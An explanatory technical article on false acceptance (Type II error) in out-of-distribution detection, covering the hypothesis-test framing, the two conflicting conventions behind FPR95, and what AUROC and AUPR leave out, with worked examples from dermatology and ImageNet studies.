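# Type II errors in out-of-distribution detection

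## What does it mean for a detector to accept an anomalous input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input resembles the data a machine-learning model was trained on, in which case it is in-distribution (ID), or comes from somewhere else, in which case it is OOD. Engineers add a detector to a model because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its existing labels to every input, even an OOD one. The detector can mistakenly reject an ID input, which is a Type I error, or accept an OOD input, which is a Type II error. A Type II error is easy to miss in use because the model returns an ordinary-looking answer for the OOD input. OOD detection is closely related to anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) puts all five into one framework.

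In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained neural networks to tell melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles), and the networks did about as well as dermatologists. The team then tested one network, Model A, on pictures of two conditions it had not been trained on: actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless waxy growth. Neither is a melanoma or a mole, so any answer the network gave would be wrong. Model A was less confident on these pictures than on real moles. But it was about as confident on them as on real melanomas, with no statistically significant difference (P = 0.754 for actinic keratosis and 0.480 for seborrhoeic keratosis), though this doesn't prove that the confidences were equal. The team also trained networks with a built-in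 option to abstain, and these rejected the two unfamiliar conditions no more often than they rejected melanomas.

### The score and the threshold

Suppose a clinic wanted to turn Model A's confidence into a detector. A detector gives each input x a number, the detector score S(x), and a higher score means "more like the training data". The clinic picks a threshold τ, accepts x if S(x) is at or above τ, and rejects it otherwise. Four things can happen:

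| | Accepted: S(x) ≥ τ | Rejected: S(x) < τ |
|---|---|---|
| ID input (a mole or a melanoma) | correct acceptance | false rejection (Type I error) |
| OOD input (a keratosis) | false acceptance (Type II error) | correct rejection |

Young and colleagues set no such threshold for Model A, so their study gives no false-acceptance rate. It does show that the clinic could not set a threshold that accepts most melanomas, the pictures it most needs to read, without also accepting most of the keratoses.

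The table covers only the detector's decisions. If the detector accepts a melanoma and the classifier then labels it a mole, the detector is still correct by the usual definition. Some researchers think this is the wrong definition, for reasons given below.

### The two errors as a hypothesis test

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, set the problem out as a statistical test on a single input. Write P₀ for the distribution of the training inputs. The null hypothesis is that x came from P₀, and the alternative is that it did not:

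H₀: x ~ P₀  against  H₁: x ≁ P₀

To reject H₀ is to declare x OOD. The two error rates are then

α = P( S(x) < τ | H₀ ), the false-rejection rate

β = P( S(x) ≥ τ | H₁ ), the false-acceptance rate

The formulation is still in use, for instance in *TSRE* (2025).

The designer chooses α by setting a threshold that leaves that share of a set of ID inputs below it. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) gives 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 as typical values. Once the threshold is set, the OOD data determine β, so the designer does not choose it directly.

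Zhu and colleagues explain in an appendix that β is what OOD researchers report as the false positive rate. At α = 0.05, it is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. "Positive" here means ID. If a paper treats OOD as the positive class, "false positive" can refer to false rejection instead.

The main text of that paper rejects an input when its score is at or below the threshold, but the appendix reverses the inequality. The main text is right because the score is high for ID data, and the formulas above follow it. A more serious source of confusion is that *FLatS* (2023), a paper on likelihood-ratio scores, takes "x is OOD" as its null hypothesis, which makes accepting an OOD input a Type I error. "False acceptance" is the safer term because it means the same thing whichever hypothesis is the null.

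Usually no threshold makes both errors small, because the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap. In this sketch, the ID scores (i) follow a bell curve centred on 2 and the OOD scores (o) follow one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The mark # shows where the curves overlap.

```
         ooo|     iii
       ooooo|oo iiiiiii
      oooooo|oo#iiiiiiii
     ooooooo|o###iiiiiiii
    oooooooo|#####iiiiiiii
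  oooooooo##|#######iiiiiiii
------------+-----------------> score
  rejected  τ   accepted
```

β is the area under the OOD curve to the right of the line, and α is the area under the ID curve to the left of it. With the line at about 0.36, the detector rejects 5% of ID inputs and accepts 36% of OOD inputs. Rejecting only 1% of ID inputs with the same detector requires moving the line down to −0.33, which raises β to 63%, while allowing 10% false rejections lowers β to 24%.

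### The best possible score, and why nobody has it

Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a score whose ID and OOD distributions overlap less, and there is a known limit to how good a score can be. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the probability densities of ID and OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no test achieves a smaller β at a given α than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x). Zhang and Wischik (2022) apply the lemma in this form in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) treat OOD as the positive class and reach the same result, that thresholding the ratio flags the largest possible share of OOD inputs for any given share of ID inputs flagged by mistake.

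The difficulty is that p_out is unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that it would have to describe every class of thing outside the training data. A detector can avoid this problem by scoring inputs by p_in alone and rejecting those that would be rare in training. *FLatS* points out that this amounts to assuming a uniform p_out, with OOD inputs spread evenly over the whole space.

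Zhang and Wischik give an example of what can go wrong. The training data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The OOD data also have mean 0 but a tiny standard deviation, so they cluster in the middle of the training data. A model that has learned p_in perfectly will give the OOD data a higher average density than the training data.

If the spike has a standard deviation of 0.1 and α is 5%, a detector that scores by p_in accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96. That range contains practically the entire spike, so β is about 100%. The likelihood ratio rule rejects the numbers closest to zero (within about 0.06), which looks perverse but lowers β to 53%. By the lemma, no rule with the same α can do better. If the OOD data are instead centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the p_in detector accepts about 0.1% of them, while the rule that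 was optimal for the spike accepts nearly all of them.

### The scores that detectors use

Most detectors in the following comparisons are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from the outputs or internals of a trained classifier without retraining it. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit f_k(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the usual baseline, is the largest of these probabilities and represents the classifier's confidence in its own answer. The *maximum logit* is the largest logit. The *energy score* is log Σ exp f_k(x), which includes all the logits, though the largest dominates.

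These three scores differ in which inputs they can separate. Suppose a two-class classifier gives one input logits of 10 and 8, and another logits of 2 and 0. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so both inputs get an MSP of 0.88. Their maximum logits are 10 and 2, and their energy scores are about 10.1 and 2.1. A detector based on MSP therefore cannot separate these inputs, but detectors based on the other two scores can. Zhu and colleagues justify the energy score as an estimate of log p_in(x), up to a constant. If that interpretation is right, the energy score also has the problem with the spike.

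The *Mahalanobis* score uses features, the network's internal description of an input. The detector fits Gaussian distributions to the features of the training data and measures how far a new input's features lie from them, giving less weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary a lot. The score is the negative of this distance, so a higher score still means "more like the training data". A *vision-language model* such as CLIP places images and text in one space, so a detector can compare an image with the names of the known classes and use the similarity of the best match as its score, often after a softmax.

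### One detector, many false-acceptance rates

The formula for β conditions on H₁, which specifies only that x came from some distribution other than P₀. So β has no value until someone picks an OOD distribution, and each choice gives a different one. In the sketch above, with the threshold fixed at 5% false rejections, β is 36% when the OOD scores are centred on 0, 74% when they are centred on 1, and about 1% when they are centred on −2. A theoretical error rate also requires this choice. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) derives a Type II error rate for its detector, but only after assuming one particular OOD distribution. It has been proved that no detector can keep β low against all OOD distributions.

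Experimenters choose the distribution of anomalous inputs when they choose the test images. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) tested its detector on 50 brain scans and 50 foreign images, including photographs and X-rays, and reports 99% accuracy, or one mistake. But photographs look little like brain scans. The paper notes that other kinds of medical imaging, such as brain CT, or MRI slices with artefacts would be a harder test, and the 99% figure doesn't show how the detector would handle them.

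Researchers call out-of-distribution data far-OOD when it is easy to detect and near-OOD when it is hard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) found that detectors performed well on images from a different domain and poorly on images that shared shapes and meaning with the training data. Researchers have not agreed on a boundary between near and far. Some papers define it by resemblance to the training data, some by how badly detectors perform, and most assume that data closer to the training data is harder to detect.

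Anomalous inputs that look more like the training data are not always harder to detect. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using pictures free of ink marks and colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on pictures that had them. Red ink was easier to detect than black ink, even though it looks more like a lesion. For the Mahalanobis score, AUROC (the probability that a random in-distribution input outscores a random out-of-distribution one) was 31.5% higher with red ink than with black. Most of the 40 detectors did worse on colours unlike the lesion. The pattern held when the team recoloured the charts digitally, so a quirk of the photo collection is an unlikely explanation.

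The keratoses are an example of *semantic shift*, because they belong to a class that Model A never learned. The inked pictures are an example of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the right label for a given input does not. A melanoma with ink beside it is still a melanoma. Even so, Anthony and colleagues found that classification accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on pictures with black ink and 20 points lower with purple. Because a drop of 9 points leaves most of the classifier's correct answers intact, it is unclear whether accepting such a picture is a mistake.

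### What should count as an error?

On one view, accepting an input from another distribution is always an error, because a detector exists to notice such inputs. Zhang and Wischik take this view, arguing that "semantics" is hard to define rigorously and that it is simpler to ask which of two distributions an input came from, which can be answered cleanly with the likelihood ratio. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) present a practical argument for the same view before arguing against it. Networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse as the data move away from it, so distance from the training data serves as a warning sign that can be used without knowing the right answer.

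They object that nobody can say where the distribution ends. When they brightened test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Somebody has to decide at which factor the pictures count as OOD. They add that, strictly speaking, only the training data are unambiguously ID.

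A narrower rule counts only inputs from unseen classes as anomalous. Its major advantage is that every acceptance it counts as an error leads to a wrong answer. For example, a classifier that knows only melanomas and moles cannot correctly label a keratosis. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, describe unseen classes as the focus of nearly all existing work. The rule is also comparatively clear, though Guérin and colleagues question whether a badly corrupted picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. It does not settle how to treat data with covariate shift. Most studies leave such data out, a few treat it as ID and expect the detector to accept all of it, and a few others expect the detector to reject all of it.

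Averly and Chao tested both extremes on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers included ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and a CLIP model, a vision-language model that compares pictures with class names. They used four sets of pictures that show ImageNet classes in unfamiliar forms and scored them by MSP. With ID as the positive class, they set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

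| Test pictures | ResNet50: classified correctly | ResNet50: accepted | CLIP: classified correctly | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs, similar selection) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R (other styles) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

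ResNet50's detector accepts 93.9% of the images in ImageNet-V2. That is a very poor false-acceptance rate if every image from another distribution should be rejected, but a near-perfect acceptance rate if only images of unseen classes should be. Neither interpretation matches what a user would experience, because accepting all the images gives wrong labels for more than a quarter of them, and rejecting them all discards correct labels for the rest. On ImageNet-R, CLIP classifies far more images correctly than ResNet50 does, and its detector also accepts more of them, so a rule that requires rejection makes the more robust model look worse.

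Averly and Chao therefore propose that a detector should accept an input if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it if not, whatever its source. The detector should accept an inked melanoma if the classifier still recognises it. It should reject misclassified in-distribution images, which departs from the usual definition. Guérin and colleagues argue for the same rule under the name "out-of-model-scope detection". The detector should reject keratoses under this rule, as under the other two, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for them.

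A detector can accept most of the inputs that its model mislabels. CLIP mislabels 39.4% of the images in ImageNet-R, and its detector rejects only 7.7% of all the images. Even if every rejected image were mislabelled, the detector would still accept mislabelled images making up 31.7% of the dataset, or about four-fifths of CLIP's errors.

The strongest evidence for the model-error rule comes from a simulation. Guérin and colleagues paired three ID datasets with nine OOD sets each and ran two networks on every pair. They then simulated a *perfect* OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts every ID input, and counted how many of the network's errors it would stop. (Their positive class is "reject", so a false negative is an error that gets through.) When the OOD sets consisted of unseen classes, the median share of errors stopped was below 93%, so in at least half of those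 tests, more than 7% of the network's errors would have passed a detector with a false-acceptance rate of zero. All of these errors were on ID images. Adding more unseen-class images to the test would lower the percentage that gets through, but some errors will pass whenever the classifier makes mistakes on ID data.

Under this rule, whether a detector should accept an image depends on the classifier. Retraining the network can therefore change the correct decision, so a benchmark cannot permanently label images as ones to accept or reject. The rule also counts a lucky guess on an anomalous input as a success. And some users want to know when the inputs have changed, for instance because a clinic has bought a new camera, even if the classifier's answers are still correct. The case made by Averly and Chao and by Guérin and colleagues is persuasive for a safety monitor whose only job is to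 stop wrong answers. The rule is less convincing as a definition of OOD detection, because whether the classifier is right about an input is a different question from whether the input is out of distribution.

The choice affects both the size of the error and which detector looks best. Averly and Chao found that plain MSP was the best of five scores at detecting misclassified ID images, while no score clearly won on unseen classes. Guérin and colleagues found that the ranking of six detectors depended on whether the target was OOD inputs or model errors. Paplhám and colleagues scored fourteen methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on OOD detection and on identifying inputs where the model did worse than the best possible predictor would have. The two rankings were largely different.

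## How is the false-acceptance rate calculated, and why does FPR95 have two meanings?

Once an experimenter has chosen the test data, estimating β, the false-acceptance rate, takes only sorting and counting.

### From a list of scores to a rate

Suppose a detector has scored 20 ID pictures and 20 OOD pictures. These are the (invented) scores, from lowest to highest, with a bar at the threshold:

```
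ID    0.41 |
      0.52 0.58 0.63 0.67 0.70 0.74 0.77 0.80 0.82 0.85
      0.87 0.89 0.91 0.93 0.94 0.96 0.97 0.98 0.99

OOD   0.12 0.18 0.21 0.25 0.28 0.31 0.33 0.36 0.37 0.39
      0.46 0.49 |
      0.52 0.55 0.61 0.66 0.72 0.75 0.86 0.90
```

Accepting 95% of the ID pictures means accepting 19 of them. The detector can therefore reject only the lowest, 0.41, and the threshold is the next score up, 0.52. Eight OOD pictures score 0.52 or more, so the false-acceptance rate is 8/20, or 40%. With n ID scores and m OOD scores, the general rule is:

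τ = the largest t for which (number of ID scores ≥ t) / n ≥ 0.95

false-acceptance rate = (number of OOD scores ≥ τ) / m

The threshold has to be the largest one that accepts the 19 ID pictures, because a lower one can accept more OOD pictures. For example, a threshold of 0.45 accepts those 19 but also accepts the OOD pictures at 0.46 and 0.49, which raises the rate to 50%.

The calculation also needs a rule for scores equal to the threshold. One OOD picture scores exactly 0.52, and this detector accepts it because it accepts scores at or above the threshold. ODIN, the detector introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), accepts only scores strictly above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.52, that rule would accept only 18 ID pictures, or 90%. Reaching 95% would require a slightly lower threshold,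 which would also let in the OOD picture at 0.52.

Larger groups of tied scores can make a true positive rate of exactly 95% impossible. If the three lowest ID scores were all 0.52, a threshold of 0.52 would accept all 20 ID pictures and any higher threshold would accept at most 17. The Python packages detectors, probly and *OOD Metrics* all use a true positive rate of at least 95%, which in this case means 100%. The source code of detectors also contains a disabled line that would interpolate between neighbouring thresholds. With these tied scores, interpolation would give a false-acceptance rate of 38%, compared with 40% without it. The gap could be much wider for a score that takes few distinct values, such as a confidence that rounds to 1.00 for half of all inputs.

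### Test data or held-out data?

The evaluation code in detectors sets the threshold from the same ID scores it uses for the test. This is convenient for comparing detectors, because each one accepts 95% of the ID test inputs (ties aside). But a clinic has to set the threshold using pictures it already has and then apply it to pictures it hasn't seen.

Suppose the clinic sets aside another 20 ID pictures, and the second-lowest of those scores 0.58. On the test pictures above, a threshold of 0.58 accepts 18 of the 20 ID pictures (90%) and six of the OOD pictures (30%). The detector is no better than before, but its false-acceptance rate has dropped from 40% to 30% because the higher threshold rejects more pictures of both kinds. A false-acceptance rate at a threshold set on held-out data therefore means little without the share of ID test inputs accepted at that threshold.

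Test data can also influence the result through tuning. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and nudges each image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, which tends to affect ID images more. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and nudge size that gave the lowest false-acceptance rate on 1,000 images from that dataset, then tested on the rest. In their headline result, ODIN reduced false acceptance from 34.7% with plain MSP to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped images from TinyImageNet. Tuning this way requires a sample of the OOD data in advance, although Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images for tuning did not seem to matter.

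*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, is stricter. It tunes detectors on OOD images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test data, and on ID images removed from the test set beforehand (1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet). This keeps the test data from influencing the choice of a detector's settings, which is separate from the choice of its threshold.

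### Two quantities with one name

FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", matches the rate in the worked example only if "positive" means ID. If it means OOD, the calculation is different:

| | ID is positive | OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | ID input accepted | OOD input rejected |
| False positive | OOD input accepted (Type II error) | ID input rejected (Type I error) |
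| The threshold must | accept 95% of ID inputs | reject 95% of OOD inputs |
| FPR95 | share of OOD inputs accepted | share of ID inputs rejected |

To reject 95% of the OOD pictures in the example, or 19 of 20, the detector has to reject every picture that scores 0.86 or lower. That includes 11 of the 20 ID pictures. The same detector, with the same scores, therefore has an FPR95 of 55% under this convention and 40% under the other.

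When OOD is the positive class, FPR95 is the fraction of ID inputs a detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95% of OOD inputs. The false-acceptance rate is therefore about 5% for every detector. This version of FPR95 is useful, especially to a user who has to catch nearly all OOD inputs, but its threshold depends on the OOD data. A clinic would need a sample of OOD pictures to find the threshold that rejects 95% of them, and a different sample would give a different threshold. When ID is the positive class, the clinic can find the threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures using only its own. A detector tested on five OOD datasets therefore has one threshold if ID is positive and five if OOD is positive.

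### An example in which the ranking reverses

The choice of convention can also change which detector looks better. Suppose two detectors, A and B, both give ID inputs scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They differ in the scores they give to OOD inputs:

| Detector | OOD scores | FPR95, ID positive | FPR95, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mean −1.9, standard deviation 1 | 40% | 40% |
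| B | mean −3, standard deviation 2 | 25% | 61% |

When ID is the positive class, both detectors have a threshold of −1.645, because 95% of ID scores lie above it. For A, the threshold is 0.255 above the mean OOD score, and 40% of OOD scores exceed it. For B, the threshold is 1.355 above the mean OOD score, or 0.68 of B's larger standard deviation, and only 25% of OOD scores exceed it, so B has the lower FPR95.

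With OOD as positive, each detector's threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean of its OOD scores. For A, the threshold is −1.9 + 1.645 = −0.255, and 40% of ID scores lie below it. For B, it is −3 + 2 × 1.645 = 0.29, and 61% of ID scores lie below it. A now has a much lower FPR95 than B.

A's two figures coincide because its ID and OOD scores have the same symmetrical distribution with different means, so swapping which class is positive only produces a mirror image. In both cases, the threshold is 1.645 from the mean of the positive class and 0.255 from the mean of the other. B lacks this symmetry. Most of its OOD scores lie far below the ID scores, but they are so spread out that the highest of them overlap with the highest ID scores. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts those few OOD inputs and rejects the rest. Rejecting 95% of OOD inputs requires a threshold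 high enough to exclude some of those few as well, which also rejects most ID inputs.

Detector B is better if at most 5% of legitimate inputs can be rejected, and detector A is better if at most 5% of foreign inputs can be accepted.

### Why 95%?

Accepting 95% of ID inputs means setting α at 0.05, a conventional value that isn't based on how harmful each type of error would be in a particular use. At this setting, a detector in a clinic that photographs 1,000 moles and melanomas a day would wrongly reject about 50 of them, which might be too many or might be acceptable.

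Changing the number can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees that ID is positive. For detectors A and B, the false-acceptance rates are:

| ID inputs accepted | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 37% |
| 95% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 27% | 20% |
| 70% | 8% | 11% |

The detectors draw level when the threshold accepts about 79% of ID inputs, and A is better below that.

Accepting 95% of ID inputs also doesn't usually give the fewest mistakes overall. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At 95% ID acceptance, it accepted 30.5% of the house numbers. If half of all inputs were OOD, the detector would be wrong about 18% of the time (the average of 5% and 30.5%). With the same mix of inputs, the best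 threshold had an error rate of 8.8%.

They call the 8.8% the "detection error", a term that also has two meanings. Liang and colleagues define it as the average of the two error rates at the 95% threshold, which would give the same classifier a detection error of about 18%.

### Where the two conventions came from

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive. They justify this by the general convention in machine learning, for which they cite a 1998 paper by Provost and colleagues, and by Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 paper, which introduced the MSP baseline. In this tradition, "positive" refers to whatever the test is meant to detect, as when a positive medical test indicates disease. The convention is natural here because an OOD detector is meant to detect OOD inputs.

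Liang and colleagues also built on Hendrycks and Gimpel and chose OOD test data the same way, but they made ID the positive class. They defined FPR95 as the probability that the detector mistakes an OOD example for an ID one when the true positive rate is 95%. They published two versions of another measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), one with each class as positive. If they had done the same for FPR95, readers might have noticed sooner that the label was ambiguous.

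Swapping the positive and negative classes does not change AUROC if the direction of the score is also reversed. Two papers can therefore report the same AUROCs but define FPR95 differently.

### Both conventions in current papers

Nine years later, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues define FPR95 in almost the same words as Liang and colleagues, with ID as positive. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, also treat ID as positive and define FPR95 as the fraction of OOD images that the detector accepts. They assembled 655 images that carry the label of an ImageNet class but show something else. With ResNet50, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 80.2%, meaning it accepted about four out of five of the images.

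Two other papers, both on graphs (data made of nodes and links, such as citation networks or molecules), give the opposite definition. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) define FPR95 as the rate at which a detector misclassifies ID samples as OOD. In the second paper, a high score means ID, as it does here, so a reader can't infer the positive class from the direction of the score.

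A paper's definition may not match its own calculation, either. If a detector guesses at random, its AUPR is roughly the share of test inputs in the positive class. On Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers about diabetes, Wang and colleagues list an AUROC of 49.72% and an AUPR of 4.83% for ODIN. That AUROC is no better than guessing, so about 5% of the test inputs should be positive. The usual ID test set for Pubmed contains 1,000 papers. If the OOD set is an altered copy of the whole network, ID inputs make up 1,000 of 20,717 test inputs, or 4.83%, which matches the AUPR.

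The match suggests that ID was the positive class. The ODIN figures come from earlier work, but the new detector's results fit the same explanation. Its AUPR on Pubmed is 80.73%. With OOD as the positive class and 95% of the data, random guessing would score about 95%. If the code used the same positive class for FPR95, the figures that Wang and colleagues describe as false rejections are false acceptances.

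Zhang and colleagues correctly describe FPR95 as performance at a specific threshold. Wang and colleagues describe it as independent of the threshold, but the researcher avoids picking a threshold by hand only because the 95% rule determines it.

### Both conventions in software

Evaluation packages also differ in which class they treat as positive. The detectors package uses ID, while pytorch-ood uses OOD in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*. The pytorch-ood documentation nevertheless refers readers to Liang and colleagues, who treat ID as positive, for an explanation of the metric.

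In *metric utils*, a script on GitHub, the positive class is whichever set of scores the user passes in as "pos", so only the line of code that calls the function shows which convention is in use. According to deel-ai's documentation, OOD has the label 1 by default, but users can combine other error rates. With OOD as positive, a user can get the false-acceptance rate by asking for the false negative rate at a 95% true negative rate, which is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

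The direction of the score can also cause errors. The function in probly treats larger scores as indicating OOD, but its documentation mentions softmax confidence as a possible score, and confidence is normally larger for ID inputs. If a user passed in the 40 scores from the worked example unchanged, the function would return an FPR95 of 100%. Reversing their signs first would give the correct OOD-positive figure, 55%.

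### What a paper needs to state

A reader can interpret an FPR95 only if the paper states which class is positive, which rate the threshold fixes at 95%, and which data were used to set the threshold. If the threshold was set on held-out data, the paper should also report the fixed rate as measured on the test data, which will seldom be exactly 95%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues refer to the threshold that "correctly classifies 95% of the ID data", and Liang and colleagues use a similar phrase. Both mean that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, but a reader could think the classifier labels 95% of them correctly. A clear report of the worked example would be "The detector accepted 40% of OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of the ID test images."

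## What do AUROC and other summary scores leave out?

A false-acceptance rate describes a detector at one threshold. To describe the detector at every threshold, researchers lower the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plot the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted, which gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top, while random guessing gives the diagonal.

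The area under this curve is AUROC, the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, give the formula with half credit for ties, which with higher scores for ID inputs becomes:

AUROC = P(S_ID > S_OOD) + ½ P(S_ID = S_OOD)

The 20 ID and 20 OOD pictures in the earlier example make 400 pairs. The ID picture scores higher in 350 of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 350.5/400, or 87.6%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures, the detector also accepts 40% of OOD pictures.

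### An average over every threshold

Those two figures are compatible because AUROC is 100% minus an average false-acceptance rate, and the average gives equal weight to every level of ID acceptance from 0% to 100%. Detectors A and B from the previous section both have an AUROC of about 91%, although A accepts 40% of OOD inputs at the 95% threshold and B accepts 25%. Splitting the average into three ranges shows how they come out level:

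| ID inputs accepted | A: average false-acceptance rate | B: average false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 50–95% | 13% | 13% |
| 95–100% | 56% | 32% |
| Whole range | 9% | 9% |

B is far better in the range a clinic would probably care about, but that range makes up only a twentieth of the average. A is slightly better at thresholds that reject more than half of all legitimate inputs. Hardly anyone would use those thresholds, but they make up half of the average, which is enough to cancel B's advantage.

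Real detectors can also have a similar or higher AUROC on one set of OOD images than on another, yet accept more of them. Liang and colleagues tested plain MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. On cropped TinyImageNet pictures, the detector had an AUROC of 82.0% and accepted 66.6% of the pictures at the 95% threshold. On images of random noise, its AUROC rose to 84.3%, but it accepted 99.2% of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues found AUROCs within a point of each other on Fi-ImageNet-1k and IN1k-OOD, two sets of OOD images for ImageNet, but false-acceptance rates of 65.0% and 48.2%.

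A detector with a middling AUROC can also do little better than random guessing at a strict threshold. In a test by Cai and colleagues on synthetic graphs, one detector had an AUROC of 61.1% and accepted 91.6% of nodes from unseen classes. Random guessing would have accepted 95%.

A detector can score above 50% AUROC, the level expected from guessing, without detecting any anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, checks for this on a simulated moon-landing task by labeling the later part of each run "anomalous" although nothing has changed. One detector still averaged an AUROC of 67.5% because its scores drifted during each run. On that task, an AUROC in the high sixties would therefore be no evidence that the detector had detected an anomaly. To correct for drift, the benchmark compares anomalous and clean scores from the same point in a run.

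### Why researchers use it anyway

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced AUROC to the field in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They rejected plain accuracy because a detector can score well on it by always guessing the more common class. AUROC also avoids the need to choose a threshold, which would require deciding how to weigh false positives against false negatives. A general benchmark has no basis for that decision. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) similarly argues that a score without a threshold cannot be biased by the choice of one.

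This is a good argument when no operating point has been agreed. The ranking of A and B depends on whether the threshold accepts more or less than about 79% of ID inputs, so a researcher who reports only the 95% figure favours B without saying so. A single threshold also misleads for the noise images. The detector accepted 99.2% of them, which makes it look useless against noise, but an AUROC of 84.3% means that most ID images outscored the typical noise image. The noise scores must therefore lie mostly above the bottom 5% of ID scores and below most of the rest. If they are tightly bunched, a threshold that rejected about 16% of ID images would have rejected nearly all the noise.

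If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better at every threshold and has the higher AUROC. But a detector with the higher AUROC can still be worse at the threshold someone needs. AUROC is therefore reasonable for a first comparison of many detectors, but a poor basis for deploying one. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale that rates an AUROC of 80–90% as "Good", though they called it debatable and imprecise. The detector that accepted 99.2% of the noise images scored in that range.

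### AUPR and the mix of test data

ROC curves don't depend on how many ID and OOD inputs are in the test, since each axis is a share of one group. *Precision* does depend on it. Precision is the share of inputs a detector assigns to the positive class that really belong there, and *recall* is another name for the true positive rate. If OOD is positive, precision is the share of rejected inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs rejected. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) is the average precision over all levels of recall. Cai and colleagues calculate it by going down the list of distinct scores, starting with the most suspicious:

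AUPR = Σ (R_j − R_{j−1}) P_j

Here P_j and R_j are the precision and recall after including every input down to the j-th score, and R_0 is 0.

At the 95% threshold, detector B rejects 75% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. If half of the test inputs are OOD, 94% of its rejections are correct. If 1% are OOD, only 13% are correct, with the same detector and the same threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel published results that show the effect on AUPR:

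| Test | AUROC | OOD share of test | AUPR, ID positive | AUPR, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes | 95% | 67% | 89% | 97% |
| Film reviews against product reviews | 95% | 11% | 99% | 60% |

The two tests use different classifiers, so their ROC curves may also differ in shape. But each AUPR is high when its positive class is common and lower when that class is rare.

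Hendrycks and Gimpel added AUPR because they thought AUROC unsuitable when one class is much rarer than the other. Wang and colleagues likewise write that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. AUROC does not change with the share of OOD inputs, but when they are rare, someone checking the rejected inputs will find that most are legitimate. AUPR measures this only if the test has the same mix of inputs as real use, and a benchmark's OOD share usually reflects the sizes of its datasets.

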